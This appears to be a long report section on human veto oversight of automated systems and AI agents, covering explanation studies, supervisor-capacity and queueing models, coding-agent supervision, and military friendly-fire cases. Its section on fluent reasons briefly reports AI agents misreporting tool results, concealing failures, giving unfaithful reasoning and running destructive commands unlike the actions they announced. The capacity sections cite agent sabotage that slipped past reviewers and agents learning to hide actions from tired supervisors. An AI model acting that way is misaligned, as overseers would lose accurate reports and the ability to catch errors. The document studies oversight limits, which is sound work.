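In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, judging book reviews in the same way, and answering logic questions from the US law school admission test. They chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person, at 84% on the reviews and 65% on the logic questions. If the AI had been far more accurate than people, anything that made them defer to it would have raised their scores, even if they checked nothing.

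People who saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence score judged 89% of beer reviews correctly, better than either people or the AI alone. Those who also saw highlighted words as an explanation scored 88%, and explanations made no significant difference in the other two tasks either.

The averages concealed two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong, so their accuracy rose when it was right and fell when it was wrong. A supervisor with a veto would therefore block fewer correct actions but let more mistakes through. On the book reviews, explanations improved accuracy in both cases, by 5% when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could easily spot its mistakes there.

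In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) suspected that people in such experiments had little reason to read the explanations, because checking one took about as much effort as doing the task. The researchers ran five studies with 731 people, using mazes with four possible exits and a simulated AI that named the right exit 80% of the time.

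In the first study, with 340 people, highlighting the AI's path reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, but not in the small or medium ones. Written directions ("left, up, right") did not reduce it even in the largest mazes, presumably because people had to trace them on the maze themselves. In another study, people relied less on wrong advice when each correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

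One display turned the path blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody who saw it followed a wrong recommendation. But only 15 people saw it, with three wrong recommendations each. Even if people followed 6% of wrong recommendations, they would follow none in 45 attempts about one time in 16. A program that can mark its own mistake has already detected it, so in a veto design it should hold the action instead of asking a person to stop it. Also, every wrong recommendation in these studies came with a path that visibly crossed a wall, but a real program can give a credible reason for a wrong action.

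Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried to make people think before deferring to an AI. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and tried to pick out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, so that it could be replaced. A simulated AI identified it correctly 75% of the time. Some people saw its advice and explanation immediately. Others got one of three "cognitive forcing" designs that made them click to see the advice, answer once before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

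When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice from the start followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people in the forcing designs. The forcing designs raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. But people without AI found it 49% of the time on the same pictures, so the forcing designs recovered less than half of the lost accuracy.

Forcing did not improve overall accuracy, which was 57% with it and 56% without. Since a quarter of the recommendations were wrong, these figures imply that forcing made people do worse when the AI was right, finding the ingredient about 67% of the time instead of 72%. That loss matters more when nearly every action is correct. If 2% of announced actions were wrong and forcing changed the accuracy of veto decisions by the same amounts, it would be worthwhile only if a missed veto did at least about 13 times as much harm as a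 mistaken veto.

Forcing also takes time, and a 30-second wait does not fit in a 10-second window. If the announcement is what tells the operator that there is a problem, she can hardly form her own answer before it.

### People with AI against the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference.

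People working with an AI did better than either alone on tasks where people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone where the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one study that used the same design for several tasks. At detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone scored 73%, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. At identifying birds, the AI alone scored 73%, people alone 81%, and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI. If so, explanations won't make up for the diagnostic skill that an operator may lose once a program does the diagnosing.

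A veto may be worth keeping even when the average score is lower, since failing to block a bad action may do far more harm than blocking a good one.

Most of those experiments predate the wide use of language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers, and found the same overall pattern. People working with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than the person alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. Only 171 of the results included the AI's own score, which the second comparison requires.

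This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002). The result is encouraging, but the analysis was exploratory and did not correct for the number of features tested. AI agents also searched for the papers, screened them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage. A larger problem is that people can also do better than they would alone by simply deferring to an AI that outperforms them. Explanations could therefore increase the gains by making people defer more, without helping them check the AI's work, and a veto holder would need that help to catch errors.

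### Reading against the clock

Reading an explanation uses up part of the veto window. Participants in Bansal and colleagues' experiment had no time limit and took around 17 seconds per review and about a minute per logic question. A 10-second window would have closed before most of them finished.

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, tested AI advice with and without time pressure. In each puzzle, participants played a doctor who prescribed medicines to a sick alien by applying a set of rules to its symptoms. Some got a recommendation and an explanation immediately, some got them after giving an initial answer, some got no help, and some got a random mix. The explanation was an intermediate step in the reasoning, which participants could check against the rules. Under time pressure, participants had one timer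 that counted down the session and another meant to make them finish each puzzle quickly.

In the larger experiment, with 316 people, those under time pressure over-relied on the advice more when it came first than in the other conditions, and they answered faster. People without time pressure did not show this difference. This is a problem for a veto design, which always gives the operator the machine's conclusion first. But the recommendation and explanation always appeared together, so the experiment can't show whether the explanation increased or reduced over-reliance.

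An earlier experiment with 159 people alternated blocks with and without the timers. Once people had worked under time pressure, they behaved much the same after the timers disappeared. If this also happens in control rooms, an operator used to 10-second windows might not make full use of an occasional 60-second one. However, the blocks lasted only five minutes, so the experiment is weak evidence about habits formed over months.

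Swaroop and colleagues describe other work with mixed results. Rastogi and others found that people given more time were less anchored to the AI's recommendation. Cao and others found that time pressure could raise or lower reliance, depending on the task and on when the pressure began.

In the earlier model of the veto window, a longer explanation can backfire. This example keeps the model's values for an announcement alone and adds invented effects for two kinds of explanation. A paragraph of reasons improves the operator's judgement but takes 4 seconds to read, while a single checkable fact improves it equally and halves the time she needs.

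| Display | Median time needed | Chance of judging correctly | Wrong actions stopped, 10 s window | Wrong actions stopped, 30 s window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement only | 12 s | 70% | 20% | 54% |
| Paragraph of reasons | 16 s | 80% | 11% | 57% |
| One checkable fact | 6 s | 80% | 54% | 64% |

With these values, the paragraph slightly raises the share of wrong actions stopped when the window is 30 seconds, but nearly halves it when the window is 10 seconds. A designer who tested it only in the longer window would wrongly conclude that it also helps in the shorter one.

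People can like explanations that don't make them more accurate, so asking supervisors what they want won't show whether explanations help them. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), experts in computer science and psychology had 20 minutes to check a language model's grading of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often checked every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating, and they asked for more insight into how the AI had reached its grades. In the beer-review task, however, expert-written explanations did not significantly improve people's accuracy, even though 70% rated the AI's help as useful when it came with them, compared with 57% when they saw only confidence scores.

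### Fluent reasons that did not drive the action

A language model produces its explanation the same way it produces other text, and the explanation may not describe what led to the action. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which AI agents' stated reasoning did not reflect what had driven their actions, and other work in which agents' reports concealed failures. Fluent writing makes these problems harder to notice. Showing the supervisor the agent's full reasoning doesn't solve them, because it is long and dense and arrives quickly.

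Fok and Weld argue that for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness to the program's reasoning matters less than whether it lets a person verify the answer. For example, a path that leads out of a maze is a good answer however the AI found it. They are right when the stated reason settles the question, but many stated reasons are not enough to settle it.

Suppose a flaw in its training makes the program shut down pumps on Monday mornings. It displays a message that pressure at sensor 7 is falling. The operator confirms the drop, which happens every Monday when the factories start up, and lets the shutdown proceed. The message is true, but confirming it doesn't help her judge whether the shutdown is right. She also learns nothing about the flaw, so she'll be no better prepared next Monday. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations can help people learn over time what a system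 can do.

With AI agents, the description of the action can also be wrong. An agent might announce that it will delete temporary files and then run a command that deletes customer records. Mitchell and colleagues also describe agents that misreport what their software tools returned. A fact on the screen therefore helps the supervisor check the action only if it comes directly from the sensor or the command, not from the agent's account.

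### What to show in 10 seconds

Suppose an operator has 10 seconds to stop an action. If noticing the message and pressing Stop take 3 seconds, and the command takes another second to work, she has 6 seconds left to read the explanation. At about four words a second, she could read 24 words but would have no time to check them.

The system's uncertainty is the quickest explanation to read. In each of the two sets of 50 reviews that Bansal and colleagues used, seven of the AI's eight mistakes were among the 25 reviews where it was less confident, so people could have found nearly all the errors by checking only the reviews marked "unsure". The AI's confidence percentages were unreliable until the researchers corrected them using separate data, which a newly installed program may not have. A program that relies on a broken sensor can also be wrong while reporting high confidence, and the absence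 of an "unsure" mark would then reassure the operator when she most needs to check.

Showing the supervisor evidence against the action could counter the tendency to agree. Bansal and colleagues tried this for cases where the AI was less confident. If it had labelled a review positive, for example, the display also highlighted the most negative passage. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as intended, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. Correct actions usually have some evidence against them too, so always showing it would probably lead to more wrong vetoes. It makes more sense to show it only when the program is unsure.

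An explanation that gives one checkable fact has the best support, from the maze studies and the verification argument, though neither involved a 10-second limit. Choosing the fact is difficult. If the program can compare the evidence itself, such as readings from two sensors on the same pipe, it should do so and hold the action when they disagree. The operator contributes most when the fact relates to something she knows and the program doesn't. For example, she can read "Leak inferred from sensor 7 only" in less than two seconds, and if she knows that a crew is replacing sensor 7 this morning, she has time to press Stop.

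## How many automated agents one person can supervise

So far the operator has had only one program to supervise. Employers usually want her to supervise several, because that saves on staff and training. If a second countdown starts while she is still checking the first program's action, some or all of that countdown will pass before she looks at the second.

### Neglect time, interaction time and fan-out

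Robotics researchers call the number of machines one person can supervise effectively at once the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, estimate it from two durations. The neglect time (NT) is how long a person can ignore a machine before its performance drops below an acceptable level. The interaction time (IT) is how long she then needs to get it working properly again. While one machine runs unattended, she can attend to NT/IT others. Adding the first machine gives:

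fan-out = NT/IT + 1

For example, if each program needs 40 seconds of a supervisor's attention and then runs acceptably for 560 seconds, she can look after 14 others in that time, so the fan-out is 15. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood illustrate the extremes with a car and a factory robot. A car needs steering almost constantly, so nobody can drive two, while a factory robot may run for months after a day of setup.

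The formula tends to overestimate how many robots one person can supervise. Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time by giving simulated robots random goals and timing how long they kept making progress. In actual use, people stepped in much sooner, because they saw a robot heading for a dead end or didn't trust it. Interaction time also probably grows with the number of robots, because it includes choosing which robot to attend to and recalling what it was doing.

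### Waiting for the supervisor

The formula also assumes that the supervisor responds as soon as a machine needs her. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, correct this by adding a waiting time (WT):

fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

If each program in the example waits 40 seconds on average before the operator gets to it, the fan-out falls from 15 to 8.

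Cummings and Mitchell measured three kinds of waiting in their four-drone experiment. On average, drones waited 81.5 seconds while the operator worked out and entered a solution, which the formula counts as part of IT. They waited 35 seconds while the operator dealt with another drone, and 263.7 seconds because the operator hadn't realised that anything was wrong. Quicker controls would do little to shorten this last kind of waiting, which Cummings and Mitchell attribute to lost situation awareness. It made up 63% of all waiting in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one.

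Including waiting time reduced the predicted capacity for the busier session by between 36% and 67%, depending on the software. The smallest reduction was in the veto version.

These percentages are predictions from the formula. Everyone supervised four drones, and the researchers did not keep adding drones to find the point at which operators failed. Each version had only three operators. The researchers also inferred lost awareness from inactivity, so an operator who was studying the screen without clicking would have counted as unaware. The waiting times may be too short for larger fleets, since more drones would probably mean longer queues and more forgotten problems. The exact percentages are therefore doubtful, though waiting clearly lowers capacity.

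### Limits measured with drones and robots

Experiments that varied the number of machines give very different limits. Porat and colleagues tested experienced military drone operators on two kinds of work. In one, five operators monitored the drones' health, meaning readings such as engine and communication status. With a paper checklist, they needed five minutes per drone, and supervising five drones exhausted them in less than an hour. When the screen marked abnormal values, they needed two minutes per drone and could supervise ten. With a single status icon for each drone, they could supervise 15 to 17. When they also had to trace the causes of faults, they could supervise only about ten.

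In another test, ten operators used three drones' cameras to guard a building, follow a suspicious vehicle and scan a shoreline. Seven gave up before the end. In later tests, operators with better tools managed three drones but felt lost with four. So the limit was about 15 drones for checking status and three for interpreting what the cameras showed. A veto holder who only has to notice a red icon is checking status, but finding out whether an action is right is closer to interpreting camera footage.

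The robot's abilities and the difficulty of the task also affect how many robots one person can supervise. In the simulated rescue described in *Plan or not*, the fan-out was 2.30 with the robot that could plan and 1.66 with the one that couldn't. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that performance in Olsen and Wood's simulated searches levelled off at about eight robots. More obstacles would lower that number, because each robot would get stuck sooner.

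A supervisor who rarely intervenes may still have little time to spare. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023) describes a 60-minute final, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which one person supervised four robots. The supervisor steered them by hand only for four launches and five interventions, but spent the rest of the hour watching video and reviewing what the robots had found.

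### When unanswered windows expire

In most of these experiments, a machine that doesn't get attention slows down, stops or does its job badly. Agents that need approval also stop, so an overloaded supervisor soon has a visible queue of them. Under a veto, agents keep working, and if the supervisor is overloaded, their actions go ahead unchecked. Waiting time doesn't capture this effect of overload, which is the most dangerous one. The drones in the veto group never waited for permission to fire, so their waiting must have come from other jobs, such as changing a route.

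A simple model, which telephone engineers use to predict how many callers will find a line engaged, shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the supervisor checks one action at a time, and any window that opens during a check closes before she is free. Her load, ρ, is the rate at which announcements arrive multiplied by the average time she spends on a check. If checks take s seconds and announcements arrive at a rate of λ per second, each check is followed by an average gap of 1/λ seconds. She is therefore busy for s/(s + 1/λ) of the time, which equals ρ/(1+ρ). If announcements arrive at random, the same share of them will arrive while she is busy:

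share unseen = ρ/(1+ρ)

Ten agents that each open a veto window every ten minutes produce one announcement a minute. If each check takes 40 seconds, ρ (the announcement rate times the time per check) is 0.67, and the supervisor misses 40% of the announcements. With five agents, ρ is 0.33 and the supervisor misses 25%.

These agents have the same timings as the programs in the first example, whose fan-out was 15. An employer who used fan-out to staff a veto system would therefore give each supervisor 15 agents. With that many, ρ would be exactly 1 and half the announcements would go unseen. The result is the same for any timings, because the basic fan-out is the number of agents that would fill all of the supervisor's time if they took turns perfectly.

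The supervisor of ten agents misses two announcements in five, even though she is busy only 40% of the time. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which performance dropped significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time, so by that standard she has plenty of capacity left.

The result depends on when the announcements arrive. If the ten agents took turns and opened one window every minute, she would finish each check 20 seconds before the next announcement and miss none. If a power dip made all ten announce an action at once, she would see one and miss nine. The model also assumes that she has no other duties and notices every announcement that arrives while she is free, so she could easily miss more in practice. If she misses 40% of announcements because she is busy, the maximum share of wrong actions she can stop in the earlier model of the veto window falls from 56% to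 34%.

Longer windows help because an announcement can wait until she finishes a check. The next table compares windows that require her to start checking immediately with windows that give her a spare minute first. It assumes that she takes announcements in order and that check lengths vary widely around 40 seconds (an exponential distribution).

| Agents | Load (ρ) | Unseen, no spare time | Unseen, one spare minute | Unseen, unlimited spare time |
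|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.33 | 25% | 9% | 0% |
| 10 | 0.67 | 40% | 18% | 0% |
| 15 | 1.00 | 50% | 29% | 0% |
| 20 | 1.33 | 57% | 38% | 25% |

With ten agents, a spare minute in each veto window cuts the share of announcements that go unseen by more than half. But with 20 agents, announcements arrive faster than the supervisor can check them, so at least a quarter go unseen however long the windows are.

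### People running several coding agents

Programmers who run several AI coding agents at once face a similar problem. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers at Microsoft who regularly did this. Most ran two to four agents at a time, typically three, although one described handing small, isolated tasks to 20 agents in the cloud. They most consistently missed errors and agents' questions. A coding agent that asks a question usually waits for the answer, so overlooking the question mainly wastes time. If the agent instead acted after a countdown, a developer who overlooked the question would lose the chance to veto the action.

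Long and colleagues then built a tool that planned the work, logged it and showed every agent's status on a dashboard. Sixteen developers worked on two sets of six short tasks, one with the tool and one without. The peak number of agents each developer ran at once averaged 3.25 with the tool and 2.31 without it, and developers completed 63% more tasks per minute with it. But they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting agents. The researchers did not require them to review the code, so the experiment does not show that the tool helps people catch more errors.

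Reviewing an agent's work takes much longer than noticing that it has finished. Long and colleagues cite measurements in which coding agents wrote about 34 to 47 tokens (word fragments) a second, while an average adult reads about five. At those speeds, a reader could not keep up with even one agent. They also cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage by an agent. Even when a monitor gave explicit warnings, 56% accepted the malicious code.

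*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that, in the longest Claude Code sessions, the time the agent worked without stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months. If neglect time rose from 25 to 45 minutes and each interaction took five minutes, the fan-out would rise from 6 to 10. But a longer run usually leaves more to check, and if each interaction took nine minutes after the increase, the fan-out would still be 6. Neglect time also measures how long the work stays acceptable, which may be shorter than how long the agent runs.

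Some people respond to the volume of actions by no longer checking each one. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of the reports, users had turned on automatic approval, some of them to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. Because the reports cover only cases where something went wrong, they can't show how often automatic approval causes harm.

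### Volumes inside AI companies and in war

METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, cites Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If every line needed as much review as before, a person who used to spend one hour a day reviewing code would now need eight. The Decoder reports that human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic. This is reassuring in one way, because it means that some code is waiting for a person. If code merged by default unless somebody objected, there would be no delay to show that reviewers were overloaded.

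Research agents can also produce far more than a person can follow. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes nine agents that worked in parallel on an AI safety problem for more than 800 hours in total, proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing findings. Watching all of it at normal speed would take one person 20 full-time weeks. The figure doesn't show how closely anyone supervised the agents, but whoever did must have relied mostly on summaries or results.

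An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief describes similar pressure in Ukraine. The country's Avengers system can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week from drone and camera footage, and people must validate the targets. At that peak, a new target appears every 50 seconds on average. If each took ten minutes to check, the work would occupy 50 people for 40 hours a week. The article warns of rubber-stamping, but the number of targets alone doesn't prove it, because whether analysts can judge targets properly depends on how many analysts there are. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor drones destroy incoming drones without a person approving each interception, because waiting for approval during a mass attack could lead to more deaths.

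### Groups, rankings and more supervisors

One response to these limits is to have a person supervise groups instead of individual machines, which can work well when the machines in a group do the same job. In one of Porat and colleagues' tests, operators controlling two drones as a linked pair kept a moving target locked on camera 42% of the time, compared with 31% with a single drone. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments*, an online study of large swarms of simple robots, found some tasks in which performance did not level off as the swarm grew.

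Grouping actions into one announcement hides the individual actions. Suppose a system puts 20 actions in each announcement, and 2% of actions are wrong. About a third of the groups will contain at least one wrong action, but the supervisor can't tell which action is wrong from a summary such as "adjust 20 pumps". If she can only stop the whole group, blocking one wrong action also blocks 19 correct ones. She should do so only if the wrong action would cause more than 19 times as much harm as blocking a correct one.

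Software can also rank what needs attention. The markings on Porat and colleagues' health display did this successfully, and an alert for drones that strayed from their routes cut detection time from three minutes to five seconds. Such alerts work best when the program can measure the problem directly. But in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, forecasts of busy periods distracted operators from urgent problems.

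*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) notes that a supervisor should answer the agents' most important questions first if only she can answer them, each answer takes equally long and the agents have no other work to do. But if the agents rank the questions, an agent that misclassifies its action as harmless will give it a low rank, and the countdown will expire while she checks something else. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) makes a similar objection to delegating review to AI, which can make the kinds of errors that the review is meant to catch. A program that learns from the supervisor's past approvals could also learn to hide actions she was too tired to read, because repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver, as *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out.

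Filtering goes further by removing some announcements altogether. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that Claude Code showed 84% fewer prompts when it could act automatically inside a sandbox, an environment that restricts what the agent can reach. If a filter cut announcements from the ten agents in the model by the same share, and each remaining check still took 40 seconds, the supervisor would miss about 10% of the remaining announcements instead of 40%. But about 86% of all actions, filtered or missed, would run without her seeing them. This is a good exchange as long as the sandbox is configured correctly and reliably contains the harm from those actions.

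With more supervisors, people see more of the agents' actions, if the supervisors coordinate. If two supervisors share one stream of announcements from the ten agents, and whoever is free takes the next one, 12% of the announcements go unseen. If each supervisor watches only five agents, 25% do. Sharing works better because one person can take an announcement while the other is busy, but the 12% figure holds only if they never check the same announcement.

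Real teams don't coordinate that well. Porat and colleagues compared three operators sharing three drones with one operator controlling all three. The team missed 1% of vehicles leaving a building, and the single operator missed 3%. But the team reported the same vehicle more than once in 25% of cases, compared with 8% for the single operator, and took 13 minutes to settle into the mission instead of 3.5. The single operator had extra software tools, which may explain part of the difference. Dividing the agents between supervisors would avoid duplicate checks, but supervisors could miss problems that involve agents in different groups. For example, one might let a pump shut down while another let a valve close, without either knowing that the two actions together would cut off supply to a hospital.

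The remaining option is to reduce the number of announcements. *Flow-by-Flow* argues for keeping the inflow within what reviewers can handle. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load per reviewer, above which the system must slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. For a veto with no spare time, that maximum would be about one announcement every 13 minutes if each check takes 40 seconds and the unseen share must stay below 5%. The supervisor would then be busy 5% of the time. Delaying each countdown until she is free would let her handle many more announcements, but the actions would then queue as they do under approval, and an urgent one could be carried out too late.

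## How operators handled automated warnings in air-defence and nuclear crises

Inquiries into military accidents and false alarms describe how people responded to automated warnings when they thought they might be under attack. In most of these cases, the weapon would not have fired unless somebody acted, although writers often cite them as tests of a human veto. The default outcome therefore matters as much as what the machine reported, how long people had, what other evidence they could consult and what they did.

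### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is a US Army system whose radar and computer classify objects in the sky and guide missiles to intercept them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado on 22 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two modes of the Patriot air-defence system, which Hawley had studied for more than 35 years as an engineering psychologist. In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts it, which makes this mode a veto design. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a defence against nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the computer can mistake many more objects for a target.

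The fullest public account of the first shootdown is the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). As the Tornado descended towards its base in Kuwait, the Patriot crew's display showed the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The computer's criteria covered many types of anti-radiation missile from around the world, and the jet's descent met those criteria.

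The crew had one independent check, identification friend or foe (IFF), which sends a signal to an aircraft that then replies with a code. The Tornado did not reply, probably because its IFF had lost power without triggering a warning in the cockpit. The battery could check only encrypted replies, because nobody had loaded the codes for the simpler mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace when they fired.

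The second shootdown followed an attempt to make the system safer. According to Hawley, after the loss of the Tornado, units kept their launchers on standby while the computers stayed in automatic mode, apparently because commanders wanted another check before anything fired. On 2 April, interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion level ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile, found the F/A-18 instead and shot it down.

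In effect, the standby rule had turned the veto into an approval step, and the officer gave his approval without meaning to. He either did not know or forgot which mode the batteries were in. Ruff and Calhoun suspected a similar confusion about settings in their drone experiments, where the only consequence was lost points.

According to US Central Command's summary, in a newspaper report reproduced in the AI Incident Database, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. In Hawley's account, nobody chose to fire. In both accounts, people believed the incoming missile was real. The operators at two batteries and the command centre became more confident because they thought they were all detecting the same threat. If the same interference caused the tracks at both batteries, the second battery's track added no independent evidence.

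### Did the operators have ten seconds?

Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, claims that Patriot operators had ten seconds to veto a launch, citing a 2003 document from the Army command responsible for the Patriot units. The Ministry of Defence, however, found that the crew in the Tornado case had about one minute. Bertuccelli (2004), in a set of student slides titled *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*, credits the same Army command with an estimate of 10 to 60 seconds for verifying a track. The slides are a weak source, but they suggest how both figures could be right, since later writers may have repeated the bottom of that range as the normal time.

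It is also unclear whether the crew that shot down the Tornado had a veto. Bertuccelli's slides list the shootdowns as believed to have happened in automatic mode, but the Ministry of Defence describes a crew that launched the missile itself. If the Ministry is right, the safeguard that failed in this case was human approval of the launch, not a veto.

The crew had more time than popular accounts suggest, and waiting a minute would have been useful. The Ministry of Defence concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had not focused on recognising false alarms, so the crew believed they had good reasons not to wait.

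### Was it reasonable to trust the Patriot?

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, blamed part of the problem on the Patriot system being designed, and its crews trained, for heavy missile attacks. During the 30 days of fighting, Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board put the ratio of friendly aircraft to enemy missiles at 4,000 to 1.

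At that ratio, even a very accurate classifier produces a worrying share of wrong shots. Two shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties is about one per 20,000. But *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of how well the Army had fitted the system to its operators, counts 11 engagements by US units, so those two shootdowns were 18% of the engagements.

Trusting the system could still be reasonable. A crew that could not tell true tracks from false ones could either fire at all 11 and shoot down two friendly aircraft, or hold fire every time and let nine missiles through. Firing is the better choice if letting a missile through does more than two-ninths as much harm as shooting down a friendly jet. Crews also had an example of the harm a missile could do if it got through. In 1991 a software fault kept a Patriot battery at Dhahran from tracking an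 Iraqi Scud, which hit a barracks and killed 28 Americans, as The Register (2004) recounts from a congressional investigation.

The accuracy of the ballistic-missile warnings did not justify equal trust in the anti-radiation-missile warnings. Ten of the 11 engagements were of supposed ballistic missiles, and nine of those were correct. The other was of a supposed anti-radiation missile, which was actually the Tornado. Nobody could have known these results on 22 March, but the British inquiry thought the computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles should have been much narrower, given what was known about Iraq's weapons.

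Hawley reports that the Patriot had already misclassified aircraft in a series of operational tests, but that the results did not reach operator training. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had also spent 12 years focusing mainly on ballistic missiles and had lost some of the skills needed to track everything else in the air.

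After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without approval from its own controllers. This replaced a veto with prior approval, and no Patriot fired again in that campaign. It was lucky that no more ballistic missiles came, because, as Hawley notes, they often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its crew had received warnings of possible attacks around the 4 July holiday.

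The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the ship's Aegis combat system had recorded an aircraft that was climbing and sending a civilian transponder code, contrary to accounts that a computer mistook the airliner for a fighter. Crew members reported that the aircraft was descending towards them and had sent a military code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The investigators thought an operator had probably left his identification equipment aimed at the airport, which Iran's air force also used, and had picked up a different aircraft's signal.

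Nothing would have fired unless the captain authorised the launch. He decided about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of the aircraft. During that time, his own ship's screens showed the independent evidence against an attack. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, later wrote that he had judged that the aircraft was not a threat.

Fogarty's investigators attributed the misreading largely to stress and to an unconscious distortion of the data to fit an expected attack. Cummings puts more weight on the display. It did not show how fast a target's altitude was changing, so a controller had to compare readings taken at different times and calculate the difference in his head or on paper during a battle. The two explanations are compatible, because expectations can more easily influence people's judgment when they have to work out for themselves whether an aircraft is climbing.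 But the display alone can't explain why the operators concluded that the aircraft was descending.

Vincennes is therefore a poor example of automation bias. The crew would have done better to believe the machine.

### Flight 752, 2020

On 8 January 2020, an Iranian air-defence unit near Tehran shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 minutes after take-off, killing 176 people. Iran was expecting retaliation for ballistic missiles it had fired a few hours earlier at bases in Iraq used by US forces.

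Iran's civil aviation investigators reported in 2021 that the crew had not realigned the system with north after the unit moved. The directions on its display were wrong by more than 100 degrees, so an airliner climbing away from the airport seemed to be approaching Tehran from the south-west. The operator tried to report the target to his command centre, but the message did not get through. He decided the target was a threat and fired less than a minute after detecting it, then fired again about half a minute later.

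Under the unit's rules, an operator who could not reach the command centre was not allowed to fire, but this operator fired anyway. A default of inaction protects people only if the operator cannot or will not act without approval.

Three days after the shootdown, the commander of the Revolutionary Guards' aerospace force said that the operator had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile and had ten seconds to decide. The investigators' timeline allows somewhat longer. All these details come from Iran, which fired the missiles. A Canadian government team that examined the evidence in 2021 found no sign of a planned attack but considered Iran's explanation incomplete.

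### USS Gettysburg, 2024

The best-documented recent case comes from the Red Sea, where the Houthi movement in Yemen had been firing missiles and drones at ships. On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. Both crew members ejected and survived, and a second jet narrowly escaped.

The Gettysburg's crew had just faced a volley of drones and anti-ship missiles that came "earlier than expected", according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. They mistook the returning jet for another missile.

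The next few minutes, which the Navy's investigation also covers, come closest to a veto window. The US Navy often uses what it calls command by negation, in which a ship announces what it is doing and proceeds unless a superior objects. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the carrier group's staff saw the first sign of trouble at 11:25, when its legal officer noticed symbols for friendly aircraft on what had been a missile track, and that a voice on the radio then said, "Stop shooting at us."

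That was the best kind of independent evidence because it came from the people in the targeted aircraft. Word of a possible friendly-fire incident spread through the staff, yet the battle watch captain, who could have cancelled the engagement or ordered a ceasefire, did neither for almost five minutes. By then the first jet could not be saved, but an order could still have protected others.

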